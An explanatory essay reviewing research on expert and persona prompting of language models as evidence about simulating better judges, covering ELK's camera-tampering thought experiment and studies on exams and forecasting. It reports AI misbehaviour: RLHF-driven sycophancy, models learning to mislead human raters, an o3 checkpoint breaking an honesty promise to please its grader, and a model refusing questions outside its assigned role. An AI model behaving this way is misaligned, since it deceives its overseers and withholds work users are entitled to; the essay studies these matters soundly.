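# Expert and persona conditioning of language models as evidence about simulating better judges

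## What a simulated better judge is and why it is wanted

Persona conditioning means making a language model answer as a particular kind of person. Users can do this with a prompt, such as "You are a world-class expert in physics", and developers can do it with further training or by labeling each text in the training data with its source. An expert persona is one defined by knowledge or skill. Most people who write expert prompts want better answers. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, also care whether the technique works because developers train language models on human judgments, and a model can learn to predict the mistakes in those judgments. One proposed remedy is to have the model predict what a better judge would say.

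### How human judgments enter a model

A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning probabilities to what comes next, given the start of a document. A model with only this training is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript of a helpful assistant at work to continue. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, to shift its parameters toward the behavior they want. The result is an assistant model, which follows instructions and is meant to give good answers.

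Human judgments come in during fine-tuning, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps. First, annotators rank several possible outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where more than one person rated the same output. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores any output by imitating how the annotators ranked. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model's overseer is the person or system whose judgments train it in this way or check it afterwards.

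These steps don't separate what the annotators get right from what they get wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes one such error, agreeing with a user's false belief. In its idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward score and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Agreement with false beliefs then rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting answers do. When β is small, a higher average score is enough. Annotators who favor agreement can produce that gap in the scores, and optimization amplifies their bias rather than just reproducing it. In the experiments, such gaps were common, and behavior drifted in every configuration tried.

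### The diamond and the camera

Better annotators would help with errors of this sort, but the problem is harder where the model has information that its judges lack. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might lose the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond on its pedestal. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. People would therefore like to ask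 the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

To get an answer, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second output, the reporter, and training it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. A reporter can do well in this training in two ways. It can translate the predictor's information into human terms and so give the answer a person *should* believe. The report calls this reporter the direct translator. Or it can work out what a person *would* believe on seeing the forecast footage. This reporter is the human simulator, a model that answers by predicting a human judge's belief even where it has better information. Both give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they earn the same score and training does not favor the translator. Their answers differ when the footage would mislead a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two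 worlds, one with the diamond safe and one with the camera hacked and the diamond gone. The footage is identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a further advantage, because training rewards it for reproducing them and penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, adds that a model that already predicts people as part of its work can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but may need new machinery to put its own information into words. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a human simulator may simply reason about the scene much as a person would, without using what the predictor has worked out, so none of this requires the model to be trying to please people.

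The thought experiment leaves open whether real training moves models toward tracking their judges. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, they fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of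 the time, respectively. Breaking a promise under an automated grader is quite different from misreporting a diamond, but the results show that dependence on the judge can grow during ordinary training.

### Whose judgment to predict

If a model is going to predict someone's judgment, one option is to have it predict a better judge. Christiano's follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, describes an idealized judge who sees the same observations as the real one, updates on them by Bayes' rule without mistakes or fatigue, and answers from the resulting probabilities. One could hope to train a model on something like this judge's answers instead of the real judge's approximation to them. An expert persona is a substitute for this ideal judge that is easier to produce.

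How much to expect from simulating a better judge depends on which judge is meant. The least demanding target is the average rater, whose habits the training labels mostly reflect. A harder target is the best people in the data, such as a physicist on physics or a careful forecaster on elections, and the hardest is someone better than anyone in the data. A model only has to select to get from the average rater to the best people, because they wrote some of the text it learned from, but it has to extrapolate to go beyond them, because it has seen no example of such a judge. Experiments on persona conditioning are mainly evidence about the move from the average rater to the best people.

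A better judge would not be enough to protect the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of better judges and find a way each could fail. If the person who planned the tampering also labels the footage, a reporter can match the labels by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. If AI assistants teach the labeler new science, the reporter can simulate the best-informed human that such assistance could produce, and it still won't report tampering that exploits physics beyond that person's understanding. A simulated expert could remove a smaller class of errors, those that the best available people would not make. Whether it would also be a safe overseer is disputed separately.

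"Better" also presupposes a standard. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for a system's designers, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have a say because they represent the public. Expertise is a reason to prefer one annotator to another when their job is to supply evidence. A representative panel has authority because it represents the public, so replacing it with simulated experts would defeat its purpose. The case for simulating better judges is therefore strongest on questions that have right answers.

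### Text prediction as a mixture of authors

A text predictor may be able to simulate a better judge because predicting text involves modeling different people. Its training data come from many people who disagree with one another, but each document mostly comes from one author with a fairly consistent outlook. Inferring what sort of person is writing therefore helps the predictor work out how the document continues.

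*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a small version of this situation, using an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labelling who wrote them, then applied a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Halfway through an article, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. Something similar appears in full-sized models. In another of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 completed a story in which an onlooker predicts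 what will happen when a bowling ball and a leaf are dropped in a vacuum. The model had a physicist predict that they would fall at the same rate, but had an onlooker who had never seen the demonstration predict that the ball would land first.

The idea fits in one line:

p(answer | question, context) = Σₖ p(k | question, context) × p(answer | question, k)

Here k indexes types of author. The first factor is the weight the model puts on type k, given the question and its context. The second is the probability that an author of that type would give the answer. A persona changes these weights but not what each type of author would say. Prompting is one way to change the weights. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also counts fine-tuning as conditioning whenever its effect is to select part of what the model could already produce.

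Suppose there are only two types of people, experts who are right 90% of the time and others who are right 50% of the time, and the model samples its answers in proportion to their probability. With 20% of the weight on experts, it is right 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% of the time. An expert persona can raise this to at most 90%, the experts' own accuracy.

| Weight on experts before any persona | Answers right | Most that an expert persona can add |
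|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 32 points |
| 60% | 74% | 16 points |
| 95% | 88% | 2 points |

The bottom row matters most for interpreting the experiments because an assistant model may sit near it. Its developers have already rewarded it for accurate answers. Marks and colleagues also report interpretability work which found that the assistant character is close to helpful and professional human types in a model's internal activations. That closeness doesn't establish a weight of 95%, and nobody has measured the weight directly. But if the weight is anywhere near that high, an expert prompt can raise accuracy by only about two percentage points. That is four questions on a 200-question test, a gain small enough that random variation could mask it. We would then expect expert prompts to rarely raise accuracy on exam questions, as experiments have found, even if the model simulates experts very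 well.

A null result can also mean that the model simulates experts poorly. Suppose the model has learned how experts write but little of what they know, so that its simulated experts are right only 60% of the time. Raising their weight from 20% to 95% moves accuracy from 52% to 59.5%, but the answers will sound much more improved than they are. It can be hard to tell from the accuracy score alone whether a model has poor simulated experts or has nothing left to gain.

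### What to check in each experiment

The first question about any experiment is whether the model had headroom, meaning a gap between how well it answers by default and how well its knowledge would let it answer. Base models are more likely to have headroom because they haven't been trained to prefer good answers to typical ones. Evidence of headroom has to come from something other than the persona prompt, such as another method that gets better answers from the same model.

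The model also needs a usable cue to the judge's quality. Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition a predictive model only on observations, never on facts. The words "written by an expert" are an observation, and many non-experts have written them. A web address attached to a document is a better cue, though someone could still fake or mislabel it. Good authors must also have something recognizable in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested this with small models trained on invented arithmetic, in which every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two of the four authors were reliable on nearly everything and the other two on almost nothing. In the other, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. A linear probe could predict whether the model's next answer would be true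 in the first version, but did so less well in the second, which had no general type of reliable author.

Last, the experiment needs a measure of correctness that is independent of the approval of the people whose errors are at issue. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and asked people to judge the answers within three minutes for reading comprehension and ten for programming. Approval rose by 9.4 points on reading comprehension, under a reward model built from general user preferences, and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely moved. With a reward model built for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. An expert persona can mislead in the same way, because an expert's manner is persuasive even without the expert's knowledge. Scoring answers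 against exam keys or the outcomes of forecast events can distinguish the knowledge from the manner, which ratings of how expert an answer sounds cannot do.

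## Expert roles and accuracy on exam questions

Users began telling ChatGPT to act as an expert soon after its release, and two papers from 2023 seemed to support the practice. In one of them, *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer in that role. When the model was asked to describe the structure of an atom, for example, the prompt included a paragraph describing it as a physicist who specialized in atomic structure. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with answers to the plain instructions, and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain one 23% of the time. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and Xu and colleagues did not measure whether they were more often correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024)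 reports a replication on reasoning problems with known answers, in which the technique improved accuracy by 1% on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

The other paper, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), did measure correctness. It tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. The prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. Experts in the question's own subject scored highest, ahead of neutral roles such as "average person", and experts from the same broad field beat experts from other fields. But every prompt contained some role, so the ranking can't show whether the matching expert role improved accuracy or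 the other roles reduced it.

Persona studies commonly lacked a no-persona control. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and names Salewski and colleagues among those without this control. It also notes that 15 of the 21 tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which ones.

### A plain prompt against 162 roles

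Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts that included a role with a control prompt that contained only the question. They tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, using 162 roles. Of these roles, 112 were occupations, such as software engineer, and 50 were relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model and others gave it to the model's audience, as in "You are talking to a lawyer". The researchers used a regression to estimate each role's effect while controlling for differences in the models' ability.

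No role did significantly better than the control. Most had no detectable effect, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model, while none of the 162 roles made a difference for Qwen2.5 at 7 or 72 billion parameters. Roles from the question's domain were 0.4 percentage points more accurate than roles from other domains. With this many questions, that difference is statistically significant, but it's far too small for a user to notice. It also doesn't show that a matching role is better than no role, because it only compares roles with each other.

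Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a user could gain by choosing the best role for each question. Accuracy rose significantly when they counted a question as correct if any role had produced the right answer. Most of such a gain can be luck, so it doesn't show that each question has a suitable expert role. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of independent runs, whatever its role. The probability that ten runs are all wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one is right about 97% of the time. With 162 runs, even a question that the model gets right only 2% of the time will have at least one right answer 96% of the time. Answers under different role prompts aren't strictly independent, but when a model is uncertain, small changes in wording can make its answer right or wrong.

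If roles had stable effects, someone should be able to predict which role will work before seeing the answers. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods. One used a classifier to identify the question's domain, with 78.1% accuracy, and then picked the role from that domain that had done best on a separate set of questions. Another predicted directly which roles would answer correctly, and a simpler one chose the role whose prompt was closest in meaning to the question. Most of these methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Better methods might still predict which role will work, but a more direct test of stability would be to run the winning role again on the same question and see whether it wins a second time.

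### PhD-level questions, experts and toddlers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give models roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested that advice on six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered questions from two hard exams, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access score 34%. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, and the study used 300 of its questions in engineering, law and chemistry. The roles included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.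 Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt to reduce the effect of lucky answers.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expert's field matched the question's. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role helped five of the six models, and accuracy fell significantly in nine comparisons. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with all five expert roles used on that exam, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gains, and Basil and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of one model. They say the same of the only significant gain on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher in the role of a young child, a gain that is hard to credit to expertise. With dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. The five gains on Gemini 2.0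 Flash are also not independent of one another, because they all depend on the same baseline.

Roles with little knowledge hurt accuracy more. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini scored lower as the layperson, the young child and the toddler, and GPT-4o scored lower as the toddler. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that gained from expert roles, scored lower as the toddler and the layperson. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models.

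An expert role in the wrong field could also do harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to be an expert in an unrelated subject, refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. Its knowledge of physics was presumably unchanged, so the role had stopped it from using that knowledge.

Two features of the design limit what the null result for experts can rule out. The baseline already included a role of sorts, since the standard system prompt told the model that it was a very intelligent assistant. Also, running each question 25 times measures how often a model gets it right but doesn't increase the number of questions. The confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points for the engineering expert and from 2.9 to 16.4 for the young child. If the other intervals are about as wide, the experiment could not have detected a gain of two points, which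 is roughly all that an expert role could add to a model that already answers mostly as an expert would. Basil and colleagues can therefore rule out the large improvement that the advice seems to promise, but not a small one.

### Fidelity as a measured quantity

Users want to know whether an expert role beats a plain prompt. For simulating a better judge, it matters just as much whether performance follows the ability the role describes. If a model gets the same score playing a professor as playing a schoolchild, we can't tell from the description whose judgment we are getting. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used three measures to separate these questions, testing nine open-weight models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

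Expertise advantage is the accuracy of an expert persona minus the accuracy with no persona. It should never be negative.

To test robustness to details that should not matter, the experimenters gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favorite colors. They again used the model's result with no persona as the baseline and compared the worst result in the group with it. The difference should be zero.

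Fidelity compares two rankings of the same personas, one by the ability they are described as having and one by the accuracy they achieve. It is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of personas whose accuracies are in the expected order, and D is the number whose accuracies are reversed. Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If accuracy rises with education, except that the graduate persona scores just below the college-educated one, then C is 14, D is 1 and τ is 0.87. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement with the expected order, and −1 means a complete reversal.

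Expert personas mostly passed the first test, helping or making no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best results came from experts that another model invented for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question about that period. Averaged over models and tasks, these tailored experts produced significant gains when their specialty was narrow, but broad experts and experts that the experimenters wrote by hand did not. On Gemma-2-27B, however, even narrow specialists hurt performance on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they helped.

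Fidelity was positive on average, but the effects were small. Each additional level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the question's domain by 0.2, and each step from a broad to a narrow specialty by 0.8. The five steps from an uneducated persona to one with a graduate degree therefore add about 3.5 points. The gap between the PhDs and the non-experts on GPQA Diamond is 31 points. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but real differences in education and training clearly affect accuracy far more than simulated ones. The two steps from an unrelated expert to a matching one add 0.4 points, the same small difference that Zheng and colleagues found with other roles and mostly other models.

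The rank correlation records the order of the personas but not the distances between them, so it can hide how small those distances are. A model whose simulated graduate beats its simulated schoolchild by a tenth of a point on every task would have perfect fidelity on this measure. Its fidelity would be poor in the sense that matters for simulating a judge, because the schoolchild would still be answering with most of what the model knows. This knowledge leakage helps explain why a described level of ability is such a weak control.

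Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Picking the worst of twelve names is again selection in hindsight, so some bad results are to be expected. But names and colors also lowered accuracy on average, which selection cannot explain. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

### When experts lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on knowledge questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. But personas improved results on safety tests. On one test, a long prompt casting the model as a safety monitor raised the rate at which it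 refused attempts to trick it into harmful answers from 53.2% to 70.9%.

They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions in eight categories, with another language model grading the answers from 1 to 10. Expert roles raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65, for science and engineering by 0.60 and for reasoning by 0.40. They lowered the scores for coding by 0.65, for humanities by 0.20 and for mathematics by 0.10. Each category has only ten questions, and the margins of error Hu and colleagues report for such scores are often around 0.4, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

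Hu and colleagues suggest that a model gets its factual knowledge from text prediction and learns to handle tone, format and safety from fine-tuning on instructions. A persona is one more instruction, so in their account it pushes the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. That would help with style and refusals and hurt on exams, and it would explain why longer personas both helped more and hurt more. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. In the role of a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

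The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues didn't let them reason or write out an answer. They showed each model five worked examples and then checked which of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability as the next token. A long preamble can disrupt that choice of letter without affecting the model's knowledge. This probably happened to Llama-3.1-8B, whose score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Losing access to some facts should pull a score down toward the roughly 25% expected from guessing, not below it, whereas a model that kept choosing the same letter could easily score 21.8%.

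The choice of roles is also a problem. Hu and colleagues had no expert role for the social sciences or for MMLU's miscellaneous group, so they used a long description of a helpful assistant instead. The figures below come from their comparison of prompting strategies.

| Subject group | Role used | Qwen2.5-7B: no persona → role | Llama-3.1-8B: no persona → role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | STEM expert | 68.3% → 68.3% | 58.9% → 45.1% |
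| Humanities | Humanities scholar | 63.6% → 63.6% | 65.1% → 50.6% |
| Social sciences | Helpful assistant | 82.7% → 78.1% | 77.3% → 21.8% |
| Other | Helpful assistant | 76.4% → 70.7% | 74.2% → 68.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the roles that named an expertise did not lower accuracy, and the whole loss came from the substitute role, the helpful assistant. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' statement that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four groups. Scores also matched to the decimal in two groups, which is odd if the prompt changed any answers. Llama-3.1-8B did lose accuracy in every group, so the harm is not limited to the helpful assistant role. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored the answers that models wrote and found expert roles neutral or slightly helpful on average. Some of the loss that Hu and colleagues measured may therefore come from their scoring method.

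### Why experts add little and novices subtract

In these experiments, describing a model as more knowledgeable rarely helps, while describing it as less knowledgeable often hurts. The same pattern appears in *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which tested several families of models in sixteen roles on 500 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.8% as a mathematical expert, 72.6% as a master carpenter, 70.8% as a kindergartener and 67.5% when told that it was dumb and lazy. The comparison did not include a plain prompt, but the expert role evidently added little, since the model did no better as a mathematician than as a carpenter.

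Personas may change only style. That would explain the preference scores of Xu and colleagues and why the mathematician and carpenter personas performed equally well. It would also have to explain why novice personas lower accuracy. A novice's manner could do this without the model simulating any particular ignorance. The prompt for the "dumb" role asked for answers "without much effort or detail", and a model that writes out less of its working will make more mistakes. A model can also stay in character instead of answering. In an example from Oh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, playing a kindergartener, was asked for the distance between two points and replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers from 1 to 10. The reply suits the role but scores zero. The refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash are similar. Style can therefore explain some of the losses, including losses that look like missing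 knowledge.

In an early study, Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car as people of different ages would, and an image classifier then tried to match photographs to the descriptions. It was right about 4% of the time with descriptions from a simulated two-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those from a simulated 20-year-old. Nearly all of this gap came from manner of speaking, because a child's vocabulary leaves out the details that distinguish one car from another. On a multiple-choice exam, the model has to pick one of the listed answers however it talks, which may be why simulated children lose much less accuracy there.

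Distraction better explains the harm that some expert prompts do. The model has to take any extra sentence into account, and names, favorite colors and longer role descriptions all lowered accuracy in one experiment or another. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models to ignore irrelevant attributes, the smaller models did worse and only those with 70 billion parameters or more improved, as one would expect if smaller models struggle with every added instruction. But distraction doesn't explain why the content of the role matters. Being a carpenter is as irrelevant to a competition problem as being lazy, and the two prompts are of similar length, yet accuracy differs by five points between them.

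The remaining candidate is a lack of headroom: the assistant already answers about as well as its knowledge allows, so a role can only make it worse. Oh and colleagues provide some mathematics that shows how training could bring this about. They study training in which an automatic checker rewards correct final answers. Suppose a model answers with accuracy *a* under some persona before this training. If the training includes personas in its prompts and reaches its optimum, accuracy under that persona becomes

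w*a* / (w*a* + 1 − *a*)

where w is a number above 1 that grows with the weight on reward. In other words, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor under every persona. The table uses invented starting accuracies and w = 20.

| Role | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Difference from default, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 97.9% | +2.7 points |
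| Default | 50% | 95.2% | – |
| Layperson | 30% | 89.6% | −5.7 points |
| Toddler | 10% | 69.0% | −26.3 points |

Before training, the expert role scores as far above the default as the layperson role scores below it. After training, the expert's lead has almost vanished, the layperson's deficit is twice that remaining lead, and the toddler is still far behind. This asymmetry can arise without experts being especially hard to simulate, once training has pushed the default close to its limit. The limit can be below a perfect score, since a model that gets half of an exam wrong has no room to improve if it doesn't know those answers.

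Actual training fits this account only loosely. Oh and colleagues measure stability as the worst persona's accuracy divided by the best persona's. The ratio on the competition problems was 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on checkable answers, 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had not, and 0.50 for the smallest Llama model. These models differ in both size and training. In a controlled comparison starting from one Llama-3.1-8B model, ordinary training on checkable answers raised the ratio only from 0.62 to 0.68. Training that also mixed personas into the prompts, as the formula assumes, raised it to 0.82.

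The best explanation for the asymmetry is that expert prompts have little room to improve accuracy, and that personas can distract the model. This also fits Gemini 2.0 Flash if its default answers on MMLU-Pro fell short of its knowledge and its successor's did not. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote *Playing Pretend*, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". This would make sense if developers have been training the default assistant to behave as users once asked it to with expert prompts.

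But the asymmetry would look much the same if models could answer far more accurately and expert roles failed to make them do so. A model can play a toddler by withholding what it knows. To play a physicist who answers better than it does by default, it has to draw on knowledge that its default answers leave unused, and it may only be able to imitate a physicist's manner. None of the four main studies used another method to check whether its models could have done better, so we can't tell from them whether the models were already answering as well as they could or were only imitating experts' manner.

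No published exam test of expert roles appears to cover a model released in 2026, so newer results have not settled whether these roles improve accuracy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, the roles of weak, average and good students, with mixed and generally limited effects, but the task was to predict how hard a question is, not to answer it. Repeating the older experiments on current models would not be enough, because an unchanged score could again mean either that the role does not help or that the model has little room to improve on that exam. The test would need an exam on which some other method, such as taking the most common of many answers, clearly beats a single plain answer from the same model. If an expert role still added nothing there, a lack of room for improvement would not explain the result.

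## Instructions to reason like a superforecaster

Forecasting tests judgment under incomplete information, whereas exam questions mostly test knowledge, so a forecasting persona describes a careful thinker rather than a specialist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which volunteers assigned probabilities to world events, and he called the small group who did consistently better than the rest superforecasters. They tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and then adjust for the details of the case. They also split hard problems into smaller ones and distinguish small differences in uncertainty. Superforecasters may be the closest real people come to the ideal judge, who updates by Bayes' rule without mistakes.

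Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

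Questions about the future also prevent a model from answering from memory. An exam and its answer key may be in a model's training data, but text written before July 2024 can't include what happened that December.

### Thirty-eight prompts and a hundred questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024 and whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. A second experiment used the same questions to test 18 mostly longer prompts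 on the same four models and on o1 and o1-mini, which reason in hidden text before they answer.

The main analysis accounted for differences between questions and between models. No prompt significantly beat the control in either experiment, and three prompts made forecasts significantly worse. The table gives the estimated effects of some prompts, where negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Change in Brier score |
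|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting persona, short | Be a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Superforecasting persona, long | The same, at greater length | −0.002 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Conditional odds, written by superforecasters | Give odds, then revise them in light of related statements | +0.023 |
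| Bayesian Reasoning | State a prior and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five candidate answers and choose the best | +0.033 |

A simpler analysis of the first experiment did favor three prompts: the two about frequencies and one that asked the model to name a general principle first. These gains are probably fragile, because they did not hold up when Schoenegger and colleagues combined the prompts that had looked best in a second experiment. Base Rate First and a request for step-by-step reasoning had each appeared to improve the score by 0.011, but together they did no better than the control. The second experiment reused the same questions, which should have helped these prompts, since any that had done well on those questions by luck would have kept some of that advantage.

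The failure of the Bayesian prompt matters most for the idea of an ideal judge. With this prompt, the average forecast was 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Forecasts further from 50% need information to support them, because if an event has a 50% chance, forecasting 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. A model can write down a prior and several updates in the right order even if every number is a poor guess.

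The conditional odds prompt shows that a procedure designed by excellent forecasters can also fail when a model follows it. Its forecasts averaged 50%, whereas the models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. One possible cause is an arithmetic error, because the prompt asks for odds and then for a number from 0 to 100. Odds of 1 to 3 correspond to 25%, but a careless conversion would give 33%.

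### Naming a forecaster or prescribing a method

The short persona prompt gives the model an identity ("You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions") and leaves it to work out how such a person would think. Base Rate First spells out the steps to follow without saying who is forecasting. If a model could simulate superforecasters well, telling it that it is one should be enough to make it consider base rates.

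There is little sign that the short persona improved accuracy. Its gain of 0.001 is about what a forecaster would get by moving from 50% to 50.1% on an event that then happens. Judging by the reported statistics, the margin of error is around 0.011 either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The persona did make forecasts bolder, putting them an average of 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, but not noticeably more accurate. The simpler analysis favored Base Rate First and not the persona. This hints that telling models to reason like a superforecaster did not get them to start from base rates, but 100 questions are too few to establish a difference that small.

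In the first experiment, these models' average scores ran from 0.208 to 0.227, not much better than answering 50% every time. It's hard to say how much room for improvement that left, because the prompts supplied no news, and some questions were close to coin flips without it. Even a superforecaster could do little with the French temperature question without knowing the current weather. But on the Crimea question, a careful thinker could get a very good score just by expecting things to stay as they were.

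### Good and bad advice from the same model

An earlier experiment can look like a success for the persona. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people an AI assistant to use while forecasting six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group used GPT-4-Turbo with a long prompt that combined an identity (a seasoned superforecaster) with a method (starting from base rates and following ten rules of good forecasting). Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

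The analysis covered 991 people. Average error, scaled to make the six questions comparable, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster prompt and 0.64 with the noisy prompt. Both groups with GPT-4-Turbo clearly beat the control group, but the 0.04 difference between them could easily be chance (p = .391).

The advantage over the control group can't be attributed to the persona, because the control group's assistant also used a weaker model and refused to forecast. Comparing the two GPT-4-Turbo groups removes those differences, but neither group's assistant had a plain prompt. Even if the superforecaster prompt clearly did better, the reason could be that the noisy prompt made forecasts worse.

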